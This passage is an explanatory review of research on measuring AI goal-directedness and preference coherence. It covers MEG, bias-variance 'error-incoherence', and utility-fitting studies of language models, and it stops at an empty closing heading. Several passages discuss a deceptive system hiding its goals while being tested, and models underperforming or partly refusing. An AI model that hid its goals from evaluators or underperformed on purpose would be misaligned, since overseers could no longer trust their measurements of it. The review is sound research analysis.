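*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's view that we can attribute goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict what it does. In the paper's example, a mouse sits in the middle of a small maze, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right, and it can tell where the cheese is. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts every move if the mouse always goes towards the cheese, but is no better than a guess if it turns left or right at random.

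Real agents make mistakes, so the hypothesis has to allow for a mouse that wants cheese and sometimes goes the wrong way. For every level of expected utility that an agent could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. This assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. For a single choice, such a policy picks action a with a probability proportional to

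exp(β × EU(a)),

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility and β is how strongly the agent favours better actions. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. A very large β means that it almost always takes the best action, and a negative β means that it favours worse ones.

The score of a policy π for a utility function U is then

MEG(π, U) = max E[Σ (log q(d) − log(1/n))].

Here d is the action the agent takes at a decision, n is the number of actions available there, and q(d) is the probability that one of these random policies gives to d in that situation. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π, and the maximum means we use whichever q predicts best. The score therefore measures how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does.

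Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions 90% of the time. The best q also gives that action a probability of 90%. If the two utilities are 1 and 0, this requires a β of about 2.2. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits.

An agent that takes the better action 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits per decision. One that tosses a coin scores 0, and one that never makes a mistake scores 1. Scores add up over decisions, so ten decisions at 90% accuracy give 5.3 bits. An agent that pursues the goal with 90% accuracy is about 40 times as likely as a coin-tosser to produce any particular sequence of nine right choices and one wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than purely random.

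Doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the scale of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary. A simpler approach that keeps β fixed would make the mouse look more goal-directed when the same preference was written with larger numbers.

If we don't know what the goal might be, we can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. When utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three possibilities: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care.

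MacDermott and colleagues tried this on simulated agents in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agents had to cross from the top left to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while a wind sometimes blew them towards it. The more often an agent moved at random, the lower it scored, both for the intended goal and for the best-fitting utility function.

The researchers then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agents still behaved optimally, but their score for the intended goal fell, because many policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting function stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their routes better than the intended goal did. The goal with the highest score was therefore narrower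 than the one the agents' policies were designed to achieve.

### What a high score leaves open

If a robot always twitches, a utility function that rewards twitching predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept that, given a broad enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal defined by its own actions. They avoid this result by defining utility only over chosen variables other than the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A function that values every outcome equally doesn't cause the same problem, because it predicts no better than a uniform guess and so scores 0.

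An observer still has to choose the variables towards which goal-directedness is measured. A language model's actions are the words it produces, so measuring its goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. If the observer leaves out what the agent is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

Choosing sensible variables doesn't exclude the vending machine either. If its goal is to give customers the drink whose button they press, and it sells two equally popular drinks and never makes a mistake, it scores 1 bit per sale, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese. We could predict the machine just as well from its design, but MEG compares predictions based on a goal only with uniform guesses, not with predictions based on another good description. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues comes closer to making that comparison by estimating the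 probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device".

MEG also gives a utility function and its opposite the same score. Sen's woman who always picks the coldest room therefore scores as highly for wanting warmth as for wanting cold. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. But this change would favour the hypothesis that she wants to be cold, which is wrong if her shivering and complaints are sincere.

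Different goals can also predict the same actions. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants anything yellow will each get the same score for both goals. An observer could separate them by adding a yellow sponge, but MEG reflects only the situations included in the measurement. As a result, two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the situation might help distinguish real goals from ones that merely coincide with them.

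Nor does the score separate means from ends. Suppose an agent's decisions D affect a final result T only through an intermediate result S. MacDermott and colleagues prove that

MEG towards T ≤ MEG towards S,

when we search over all utility functions on each. For example, if a courier's decisions affect whether a parcel arrives only by determining whether she catches the ferry, she will seem at least as intent on catching the ferry as on delivering the parcel. This is useful to an observer who can't wait for the final result. But it also means that a high score for gaining resources wouldn't show whether an AI system valued them for their own sake or needed them for something else.

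### Later work on goal-directedness

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might try its best and still find the cheese only 60% of the time. Its MEG would be just 0.03 bits. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse pursuing a goal with being good at achieving it. Everitt was himself one of MEG's inventors. The new measure is

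GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the best result that an agent with the same abilities could get. If 60% is the best the mouse can do with its nose, its score is (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 1.

To estimate R* for language models, Everitt and colleagues tested the necessary skills separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. In another, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers could use its accuracy there to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16.5 cm, the model would score 0.75.

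Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, though newer models have since overtaken them all. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only somewhat. This measure separates effort from ability better than MEG does, but it requires the researcher to specify the goal, so a model pursuing a different goal would get a low score.

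Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random, preferably one that rewards only a few states, and then chooses a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy counts as more goal-directed the more likely it is to have come from the second procedure. In small simulated environments, the best indicator of goal-directedness was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which goal-directed policies tended not to do.

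Xu and Rivera also tried to adapt the idea to language models. They trained some models on feedback about one or ten randomly chosen pieces of each text and others on feedback about every piece. A classifier could distinguish the groups from the models' internal activity, even on a different set of mathematics problems. But the classifier detects goal-directedness only if sparse feedback makes a model more goal-directed, which the experiment assumes.

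Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks in this way. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then used a classifier to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in too many different ways for the goal to be recognisable inside them. Since the classifier used the networks' weights and not their activity during the task, the result is only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method.

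Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that behaviour can't provide an objective measure of goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and we could divide these goals ever more finely. The calculation also soon becomes unmanageable when two mice pursue the same cheese, because what each should do depends on what the other will do. They therefore take a score to describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

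Another of their examples is less troubling. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, its behaviour can't show whether it wants to fall in, so a score of 0 seems right. The problem of dividing goals is more serious, and MacDermott and colleagues partly concede it when they say that MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But two observers who agree on the variables, the environment and the class of utility functions should calculate the same score.

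Examining a system's internals may help where its behaviour is ambiguous. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids written as text. Its moves were less accurate in grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

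In one test, the researchers added a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. It might have valued the key or expected to need it, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers (probes) to infer from the model's internal activity where it located itself and the goal. These maps were rough, but the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. So some moves that look like failures to pursue the goal may have been sensible given a mistaken map. An observer who knew only the true layout would count them as evidence against the goal, just as someone unaware of the delivery drone's faulty map might think it wanted to leave pizzas on the highway.

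### Splitting error into bias and variance

According to the coherence argument, a capable AI system whose goals differ from people's will pursue those goals consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems might instead fail by being a "hot mess", acting in ways that don't further any goal.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Within each category, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But the instructions for ranking coherence combined several questions, including how well a single utility function would explain something's behaviour and how self-undermining that behaviour was. A company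 can pursue dozens of goals without its departments working against one another, so it might do badly on the first question and well on the second.

The 2026 paper replaces these opinions with measurements. The researchers give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model repeats the same mistakes, to 1, when all its error comes from variation. "Incoherence" in this sense is unrelated to violating the expected-utility axioms.

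The simplest version of the calculation uses squared errors. It assigns 1 to the option a model chooses and 0 to every other option. If the correct answer is A and the model always chooses B, it is off by 1 on both A and B. Its bias² is 1² + 1² = 2 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0.

Now suppose the model chooses A 90% of the time and B otherwise. Its average answer is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so

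Bias² = (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02,

Variance = 0.9 × (0.1² + 0.1²) + 0.1 × (0.9² + 0.9²) = 0.18.

The total error is 0.20, and the error-incoherence is 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9.

This model always gives the same wrong answer when it fails, so calling its errors incoherent may seem odd. With a single wrong answer, error-incoherence equals the share of attempts the model gets right, as long as it sometimes fails. If the model spread its wrong answers evenly over three options, its score would rise only to 0.93. A high score therefore shows that the model doesn't fail every time, but gives little information about whether its failures resemble one another.

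Two equally accurate models can also have very different scores. A model that answers each of ten questions correctly 90% of the time scores 0.9, while one that always gets nine right and gives the same wrong answer to the tenth scores 0.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). In SWE-bench, the models had to fix real software problems, and the researchers recorded which automated checks their code passed. Other questions concerned safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals.

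Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question in most of their experiments. For the main multiple-choice results, they asked the frontier models for the probability that each option was correct and used a logarithmic version of the split. They report that squared errors gave similar results. They note that these were frontier models in summer 2025, and newer ones have since appeared.

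Their most consistent finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, for example, it gave a different reply almost every time.

Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

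Averaging several attempts helped too. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the model that chooses A 90% of the time, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and the error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. But an agent usually can't average over actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

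Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence was also lower on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed about the same or rose, and the trend there was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task, imitating an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this as the models learning the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

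"The Hot Mess of AI" suggests that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained. In its example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The paper makes an exception for systems trained on the wrong goal, whose errors would be consistent and would remain even if the systems became more capable. Its experiments couldn't test this because the tasks had clear correct answers.

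### The critics and the authors' replies

Soon after publication, the forum user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper switches between the technical and the everyday meaning of "incoherence". An agent can be coherent in one sense and incoherent in the other. The job candidate who trades his contract in a circle loses the same three dollars every time, so if his task is to keep his money, his error-incoherence is 0, but his preferences are a standard example of incoherence in decision theory. RobertM also imagines a model with tiny variance and far smaller bias, which makes hardly any errors even though nearly all of its error comes from variance.

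One of the paper's authors replied that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The revised paper and blog post use "error-incoherence" or "error incoherence". *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures*, another forum post, welcomes the narrower term and says that people had argued past each other because one word had too many meanings.

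In a second reply, an author admitted that the team had written the blog post hastily, but defended the paper. The author agreed that a broken model that always gives the same answer has no error-incoherence, but thought that high error-incoherence would still be better than low in a highly capable model, because any unwanted goal would be less likely to persist between attempts. That would be reassuring if the variation were between goals, but a model that pursued the same unwanted goal in one attempt out of ten, and did its job in the other nine, would have an error-incoherence of 0.9 on a test with those two outcomes.

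RobertM also argued that the results mostly showed error-incoherence falling as models got larger. For the Gemma 3 models, which Hägele and colleagues also tested, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The author replied that the relationship was complicated, but that greater intelligence didn't consistently reduce error-incoherence. The revised paper makes this more limited claim, which the evidence supports.

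Another objection is that high bias can come from a lack of ability, which is different from having the wrong goal. RobertM argued that this was true of the small models in the bowl experiment. Bias can also come from a false belief. A model that always says Sydney is the capital of Australia makes a consistent error because it has a false belief, not because its goal is misaligned. Bias can therefore fall because a model knows more, so a fall in bias is not necessarily evidence about the model's goals.

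The paper explains its results partly by saying that language models aren't naturally optimisers. Of all the ways a complex system could develop over time, hardly any would involve reliably pursuing a fixed objective. RobertM quoted an answer from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 that hardly any would produce grammatical English either, yet training achieves it. The author accepted this and said that every useful property takes work, including pursuing an objective reliably and pursuing the right one. On this view, we can't assume that training will achieve reliability first.

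RobertM thought that AI companies were already working hard on reliability, since they want systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. The author replied that the companies are trying to reduce total error, not to change how it divides into bias and variance.

More mistakes can lower error-incoherence as well as raise it. If the model that chooses between A and B drops from 90% to 60% correct because the question is harder, its error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support one commenter's view that the main finding is trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are mostly variance.

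The researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, but difficulty could still explain, in a subtler way, why the longer attempts varied more. A short argument might plausibly lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. The experiment can't exclude this because the researchers observed how long the models reasoned rather than assigning the lengths at random.

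The score also combines failures that have different causes. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to check something before acting, or weigh two considerations badly. Researchers could separate these causes by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or by prompting the model to ask for more information, and seeing which failures disappear. If repeating the instruction removed most of the failures, the trend with longer reasoning would mainly reflect poor memory and be weak evidence about the model's goals.

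### Comparing the two measures

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and should take the better one each time. The table shows its MEG per choice and its error-incoherence, calculated with squared errors.

| How often it takes the better action | MEG (bits) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | undefined, since there is no error |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0.5 |
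| 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

An agent that never takes the better action has the highest possible MEG and the lowest possible error-incoherence, so both measures give regular behaviour a better score. But only MEG relates the regularity to a goal, because it tests a hypothesis about what the agent is trying to bring about. Error-incoherence compares answers with a target the tester chooses. A low score shows that the agent repeats its errors, whether the cause is a goal, a false belief or a broken part.

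The measures also disagree about the agent that takes the better action 90% of the time. It has a higher error-incoherence than one that chooses by tossing a coin, although its choices are much better evidence of a goal. An agent that pursues the intended goal and occasionally makes mistakes can therefore have high error-incoherence, so a high value doesn't show that an agent lacks goals.

Neither measure would detect a goal that an agent conceals during testing. The author who replied to RobertM said that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve something other than what people wanted. But RobertM pointed out to another commenter that such a system could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. If it behaved as its developers wished in every test, there would be little error to divide into bias and variance, and its MEG for the intended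 goal would be high.

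## Whether language models choose as utility maximisers do

MEG scores a goal by how well it predicts an agent's actions. In a similar test, researchers gave large language models many choices between two outcomes and found that a single utility function usually predicts the answers. The function has been much less successful at predicting what the models do in other tasks.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

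In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) began with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. A model that always answered "A" would be perfectly predictable without ranking anything, but with the order swapped it counts as choosing each outcome half the time.

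The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard way to describe noisy choices. It gives each outcome a utility that varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into about 84% and 2 into about 98%. A computer adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

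Suppose a language model chooses a parrot over a kayak 84% of the time, and a kayak over a horse 84% of the time. If every variance is 1/2, the parrot's mean utility is 1 higher than the kayak's and 2 higher than the horse's, so the fitted function predicts that the model will choose the parrot over the horse about 98% of the time, even if nobody has offered it that pair. Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs left out of the fitting for which the function correctly predicts the more frequent choice. It measures how predictable the answers are, regardless of what produces them, so a program that always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would score 100%.

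Held-out accuracy rose with model size, and cycles became rarer. If a model tossed a coin for every pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the job candidate's. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also answered more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign of completeness. But the models had to choose, so we can't tell a preferential gap from indifference by looking at their answers.

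The tests with lotteries are harder to pass. In larger models, the utility fitted to a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. The alphabetical program would fail this test, because a lottery's place in the alphabet is unrelated to that average.

The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and they found some of the values disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But even the open-ended questions were hypothetical, so they tested only the models' answers and not their actions.

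### Predictable choices that are out of order

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They took 100 of Mazeika's statements and used a language model to write stronger and weaker versions, so that each statement had seven versions with more or less of the feature that made it worth choosing. They then compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers A to B and an improved A to the original, it should also prefer the improved A to B. If it chooses B over the improved A, its preferences form a cycle.

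The researchers tested 16 set-ups, running some models both with and without a reasoning step. When the models compared two versions of the same statement, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. When they compared the seven versions with a different statement, each better version did at least as well as the one below it in only 59.5% of cases.

The choices were still easy to predict. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80% of the comparisons and tested it on the rest. Given one trial in which a model chose the statement and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the versions, the figure fell to 66.4%. A model's choices can therefore be highly predictable without forming a consistent ranking.

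59.5% probably isn't a good estimate of the share of the models' preferences that are coherent. A single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, but giving the same answer to all seven counts as a pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices hardly changed from one version to the next.

The results are also evidence against a simple link between model size and coherence. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 kept the versions in order in 41.3% of cases, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 54.1%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%, respectively.

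### Choosing a task and then doing it

The models in Mazeika's study never had to act on their answers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In the first of three experiments, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from Quora. In the third, they chose between two professional tasks.

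Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. They tended to rank question types similarly, with explaining concepts near the top and making ethical judgements near the bottom. As in Mazeika's experiment, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles among them.

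Some language models had a strong tendency to pick the first option regardless of content, or the second, and the researchers had to correct for this. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the Thurstonian one, with an extra term for position. The fitted utilities therefore describe the choices with the effect of position removed.

Wang and colleagues regard their method as similar to experiments in which people have to live with what they choose. A person who picks 80 Roman numerals over 40 has to complete all 80. It is unclear whether a language model has to live with its choices in a similar way, since performing the task matters to the model only if it already has preferences of the relevant kind.

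One of the strongest results can be explained without such preferences. The researchers let models write whatever they liked and then worked backwards to questions that would elicit similar text. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every type of question that people had asked. Perhaps models like writing such answers, but they may simply pick the question whose answer they are already most likely to produce.

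### Prices and portfolios

Two ways of asking for the same information about a utility function should give consistent answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with flights, apartments and hotels. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much the person would pay for each item. They also asked how much the price of one of two offers would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

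Suppose a model judges that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a direct flight and $250 for one with a stop. The traveller should then be indifferent between them when the direct flight costs $150 more. If the model puts that difference at $90, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, especially between questions about one option and questions comparing two. Averaging repeated answers didn't remove them, so they aren't the variation between attempts that error-incoherence measures.

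These judgements were about somebody else's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are incoherent, but they do show that a model can give a stable answer to each question without drawing on one stable set of values. This may also explain the more favourable result in Huang and Diggans (2026), *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, in which nine models generated preferences for air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers stayed much the same when the researchers resampled them or reworded the prompt, but the models disagreed widely with one another.

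Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the models' own choices among investments. A typical prompt offered one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The model had to answer with a single token, the unit of text that it produces at each step. Before each token, a language model gives every possible token a score u, called a logit. The odds of answering "A" and not "B" are

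P(A) / P(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B)) / τ),

where τ is a setting called temperature that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster prove that an agent would choose in exactly this way if its utilities were the logits plus random noise.

The proof covers any model and any prompt, so on its own it is open to the emptiness objection. The logits amount to a preference for one portfolio over another only if they stay suitably related across prompts. In tests on 12 models, this relation largely held when the economic content changed. The models almost always avoided a portfolio that was worse in both return and risk, their rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they responded smoothly to small changes.

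The models did less well when the prompt changed in ways that should have made no difference. A portfolio's value to the model could change when it was moved to another place in the list or when a clearly worse third portfolio was added. Suppose a model is twice as likely to choose A as B. If a poor third option attracts 10% of its choices, A should get 60% and B 30%, which keeps the ratio at two to one. In the tests, the ratio often shifted. This usually changed how strongly the model preferred one portfolio but not which one it preferred, so it affected the outcome only when two portfolios were nearly tied.

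Every model was averse to risk, though to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster were also able to give an open-weight model a chosen attitude to risk, with high precision, by training it further. A developer can therefore make a model's choices fit a particular utility function, at least in a narrow task. Changing the wording of a task can also have a large effect. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists in the Federal Reserve System, found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games, but that hiding the social context shifted their choices.

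### Whether the preferences carry over

If a utility function describes a goal, it should help to predict behaviour outside the test used to fit it. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five models ranked 72 entities. Rankings based on pairwise choices had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models wrote out in full. The models could also put the entities in alphabetical order when asked, and that order was unrelated to their preferences.

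The researchers then asked, in separate conversations, which of two entities a user should donate to. The answers tracked the models' own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences. But recommending a donation is close to stating a preference, so the correlations may only mean that the models answered two similar questions in the same way.

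In a reading test further removed from the original question, the user would donate prize money to an entity if the model answered correctly. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. On complex tasks that required the models to work as agents, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

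In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four models choose whether to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked for the probability that the patient was ill, and then worked out which losses for each kind of error best explained the decisions. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. If the probability of illness is 30%, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.7 and ruling it out 1.2, so the model should defer. At 70%, diagnosing has an expected loss of 0.3 and is the best choice.

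The fitted costs reproduced 61% to 82% of the models' decisions, while the costs that models gave when asked about their priorities reproduced only 24% to 60%. A utility function fitted to choices can thus describe a model better than the model's own account. Yet some models deferred almost every time, and a function that assigns deferring a very low cost will predict that habit without showing much about how the model weighs errors.

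Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far, and sometimes moved the wrong way. Including a probability in the prompt raised the match to between 85% and 100%, but it also changed the costs that best fitted the decisions, so those costs depended partly on how the researchers asked the question.

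*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models' preferences did not carry over from one setting to another. Their answers to standard questions designed to measure preferences put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment than their choices in strategic games did.

### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for something they want, as people usually do. They fitted separate utility functions to seven models' choices about saving people of different religions, people from different countries and animals of different species, and about enacting different policies. The functions predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. When outcomes differed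 only in how many members of the same group survived, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. In one essay prompt, a sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas if the model's essay on bike lanes won a competition. Each model received pairs of prompts that differed only in the outcome the sponsor would fund, one from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without access to the outcomes.

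The judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs a tie. In the other 3,865, the text written for the preferred outcome won about half the time. The researchers used the same method to test three other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Average win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
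| Request for effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The request for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome clearly improved it in none. The request also made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added 0.3 and 1.6 words respectively. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

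### What the null result can show

The comparison between preferred and less preferred outcomes would not, on its own, refute the claim that the models maximise utility. For a utility maximiser, extra effort is worthwhile if

(increase in the chance of winning) × (u(outcome) − u(losing)) > cost of effort.

Suppose more care would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If winning is worth 20 more than losing, the extra care is worth 2. If winning is worth only 1 more, the extra care is worth 0.1. If taking that care lowers the agent's utility by 0.5, the agent would try harder only in the first case. But if care doesn't lower its utility, the agent should do its best in both cases, and the judges would find no difference.

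The models probably weren't already doing their best, because asking them for effort improved their work. Both prompts in that test promised money for a children's hospital, so the models had room to improve even with a good outcome at stake. Yet the prospect of saving as many as 1,000 people didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Unless effort itself had a large disutility for the models, they weren't using their abilities to maximise the fitted utilities.

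The models may have failed to write better for the promised outcome because they didn't connect the two. A request for effort is a direct request for better work, and developers train models to follow requests. A promised outcome is only an indirect reason to write better, and the prompt also included an instruction to focus solely on the topic. The success of the request therefore shows that the models could write better, but not that they wanted anything.

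A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's account of the experiment, suggested that the models also might not have believed the story about the sponsor. Ackerman replied that their written reasoning rarely showed suspicion, and that harmful outcomes affected essay quality in the same kind of prompt. That effect shows that the models took the sponsor's plans into account. But a model trained not to help with weapons research might write a worse essay for such a sponsor even if it believed the sponsor was fictional.

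Slama and colleagues chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and they removed outright refusals before comparing the texts. The lower quality of the remaining texts may therefore have been a form of partial refusal. They cite earlier work in which models strategically underperformed when instructed to, but they did not instruct models to do worse in this study.

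Bad outcomes may also matter more than good ones because a model might rank them below nothing happening. Forced choices cannot show this, since they show only which of two outcomes a model ranks higher. Saving one person is presumably better than saving nobody, even if it comes near the bottom of a list. But the lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide ban on abortion, which a model might rank below no change. A utility maximiser with that ranking would have a reason to lose the competition.

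There is a hint of this in the results. In the tenth of pairs with the largest difference in utility, the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this effect entirely to the policies, where the models seemed to do worse work for those they ranked low. However, Zhou and Ackerman found no significant trend within the policies or any other subject, so the effect may have been due to chance.

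The confidence interval excludes an effect as large as that of calling the model a world-class writer, but a preferred outcome could still improve quality slightly. The result is also limited to writing tasks. Zhou and Ackerman looked for writing tasks that strong encouragement improved, because it didn't raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. That was sensible, since an incentive can't improve work that has no room for improvement, but a model might pursue an outcome in ways other than writing better. The researchers also left out the most advanced models of the time because of the cost.

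### Predictable choice as evidence of a goal

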